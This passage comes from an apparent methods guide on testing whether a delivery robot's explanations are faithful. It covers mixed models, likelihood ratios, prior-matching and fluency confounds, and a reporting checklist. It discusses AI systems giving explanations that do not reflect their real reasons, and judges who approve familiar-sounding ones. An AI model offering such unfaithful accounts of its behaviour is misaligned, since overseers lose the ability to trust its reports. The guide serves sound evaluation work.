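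Each judge in the robot test sees all four cells, so Barr and colleagues would let all four b values vary from judge to judge, because letting only general leniency vary can produce far too many false positives. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) reply in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that the fullest model can make real effects harder to detect, so an evaluator with little data may have to simplify it and say so. If the cells use different scenes, He and Lee (2022) suggest in *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* letting the variation between scenes differ from cell to cell.

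### Reading the result

In the replays of the real robot, leaving out the unclear cases, 80 of the 170 explanations that cited a person were faithful, which gives a starting probability of 47%. Approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.13, so it raises the probability that such an explanation is faithful only to 50%. Rejection lowers it to 31%. The company should therefore stop treating approval as confirmation, though it could still use rejections to decide which slowdowns to investigate first.

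Other results would have called for different decisions. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the approval rates for faithful and unfaithful explanations, and the third column gives the share of the real robot's "person" explanations that the replays support.

| Matches the prior | Contradicts the prior | Supported by replays | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 20% | 85%, 15% | 47% | Judges can tell which explanations are faithful, and the company can use their approvals |
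| 90%, 80% | 45%, 15% | 47% | Judges mostly approve what fits the prior, and approving a familiar explanation adds little |
| 90%, 90% | 15%, 15% | 47% | Approval measures only agreement with the prior |
| 95%, 95% | 95%, 95% | 47% | Judges approve everything and may not be checking |
| 60%, 80% | 15%, 45% | 47% | Something else differs between the cells, or someone has swapped the labels |
| 90%, 80% | 45%, 15% | 95% | The robot has adopted the human concept, and its explanations are faithful |

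The last row has the same approval rates as the second because those rates describe the judges, who have not changed. The robot has changed, and the judges are now right to approve its explanations. But the company can trust these explanations because of the replays, not the approval rates, and only in places similar to those it simulated.

### Common failures

The most common failure is probably having too few cases that contradict the prior. In the company's records, 82% of explanations cite a person, so a random sample would contain few that don't. If faithful explanations are also more likely to match the prior, judges will seem better than they are. Suppose 90% of faithful explanations and 50% of unfaithful ones cite a person. With the approval rates from the main example, judges would approve 85.5% of faithful explanations and 47.5% of unfaithful ones. This 38-point gap is almost twice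 the 20-point gap found with equal cells, and the extra 18 points come entirely from the judges' preference for familiar explanations.

An evaluation can also fail because one explanation is more fluent than the other. Sadab and Sakhawat found that the number of emojis a model used explained 78.7% of the variation in the models' average ratings. When they compared only answers with the same number of emojis, the sixth-placed model moved up to first. In the robot test, both explanations follow the same template. If the program had written them, the explanations about people might well have been more fluent because it had written so many like them, and part of the 55-point advantage would then have come from the writing. Evaluators can match length and ask separate people to rate fluency, but they can't remove the difference completely, because a familiar idea is easier to read even in identical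 wording.

The most serious failure is testing faithfulness with the same human prior. If an engineer assumes that an explanation citing a person is faithful unless something looks wrong, the labels will reflect the belief being tested. Some published faithfulness tests for language models can have a milder version of this problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) relies on an observer's forecasts, so it needs some questions where the observer's own beliefs lead to wrong forecasts. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) checks whether an explanation mentions the concepts that most affect a model's answer, but someone or something has to list the concepts to test first, and a list that included only people would have missed the yellow line.

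Even random errors in the labels shrink the gap. If 20% of the labels in each "person" cell were wrong, the approval rates would be 88% and 82%, a gap of 6 points instead of 10.

### What to report

A reader can check an evaluation of this kind if the report includes:

- the human priors in the system's training, how each got in, and which of them the judges share
- the evidence that each explanation was faithful or unfaithful, and the number of unclear cases left out
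- approvals and total judgements for all four cells
- the score of the prior-only baseline, and who or what wrote it
- the number of judges, scenes and judgements per judge, and how the evaluator chose the judges
- the judges' pay, practice and time limits, because time pressure makes people rely more on their beliefs, as González and colleagues point out
- sensitivity, threshold and likelihood ratios, with intervals that allow for differences between judges and scenes
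- the length and rated fluency of the explanations in each cell
- the passing score and stopping rules, the date on which the evaluator wrote them down, and any later changes
- the tests that the evaluator skipped, and why
- the decision that depends on the result, and the share of explanations thought to be faithful before anyone judged them
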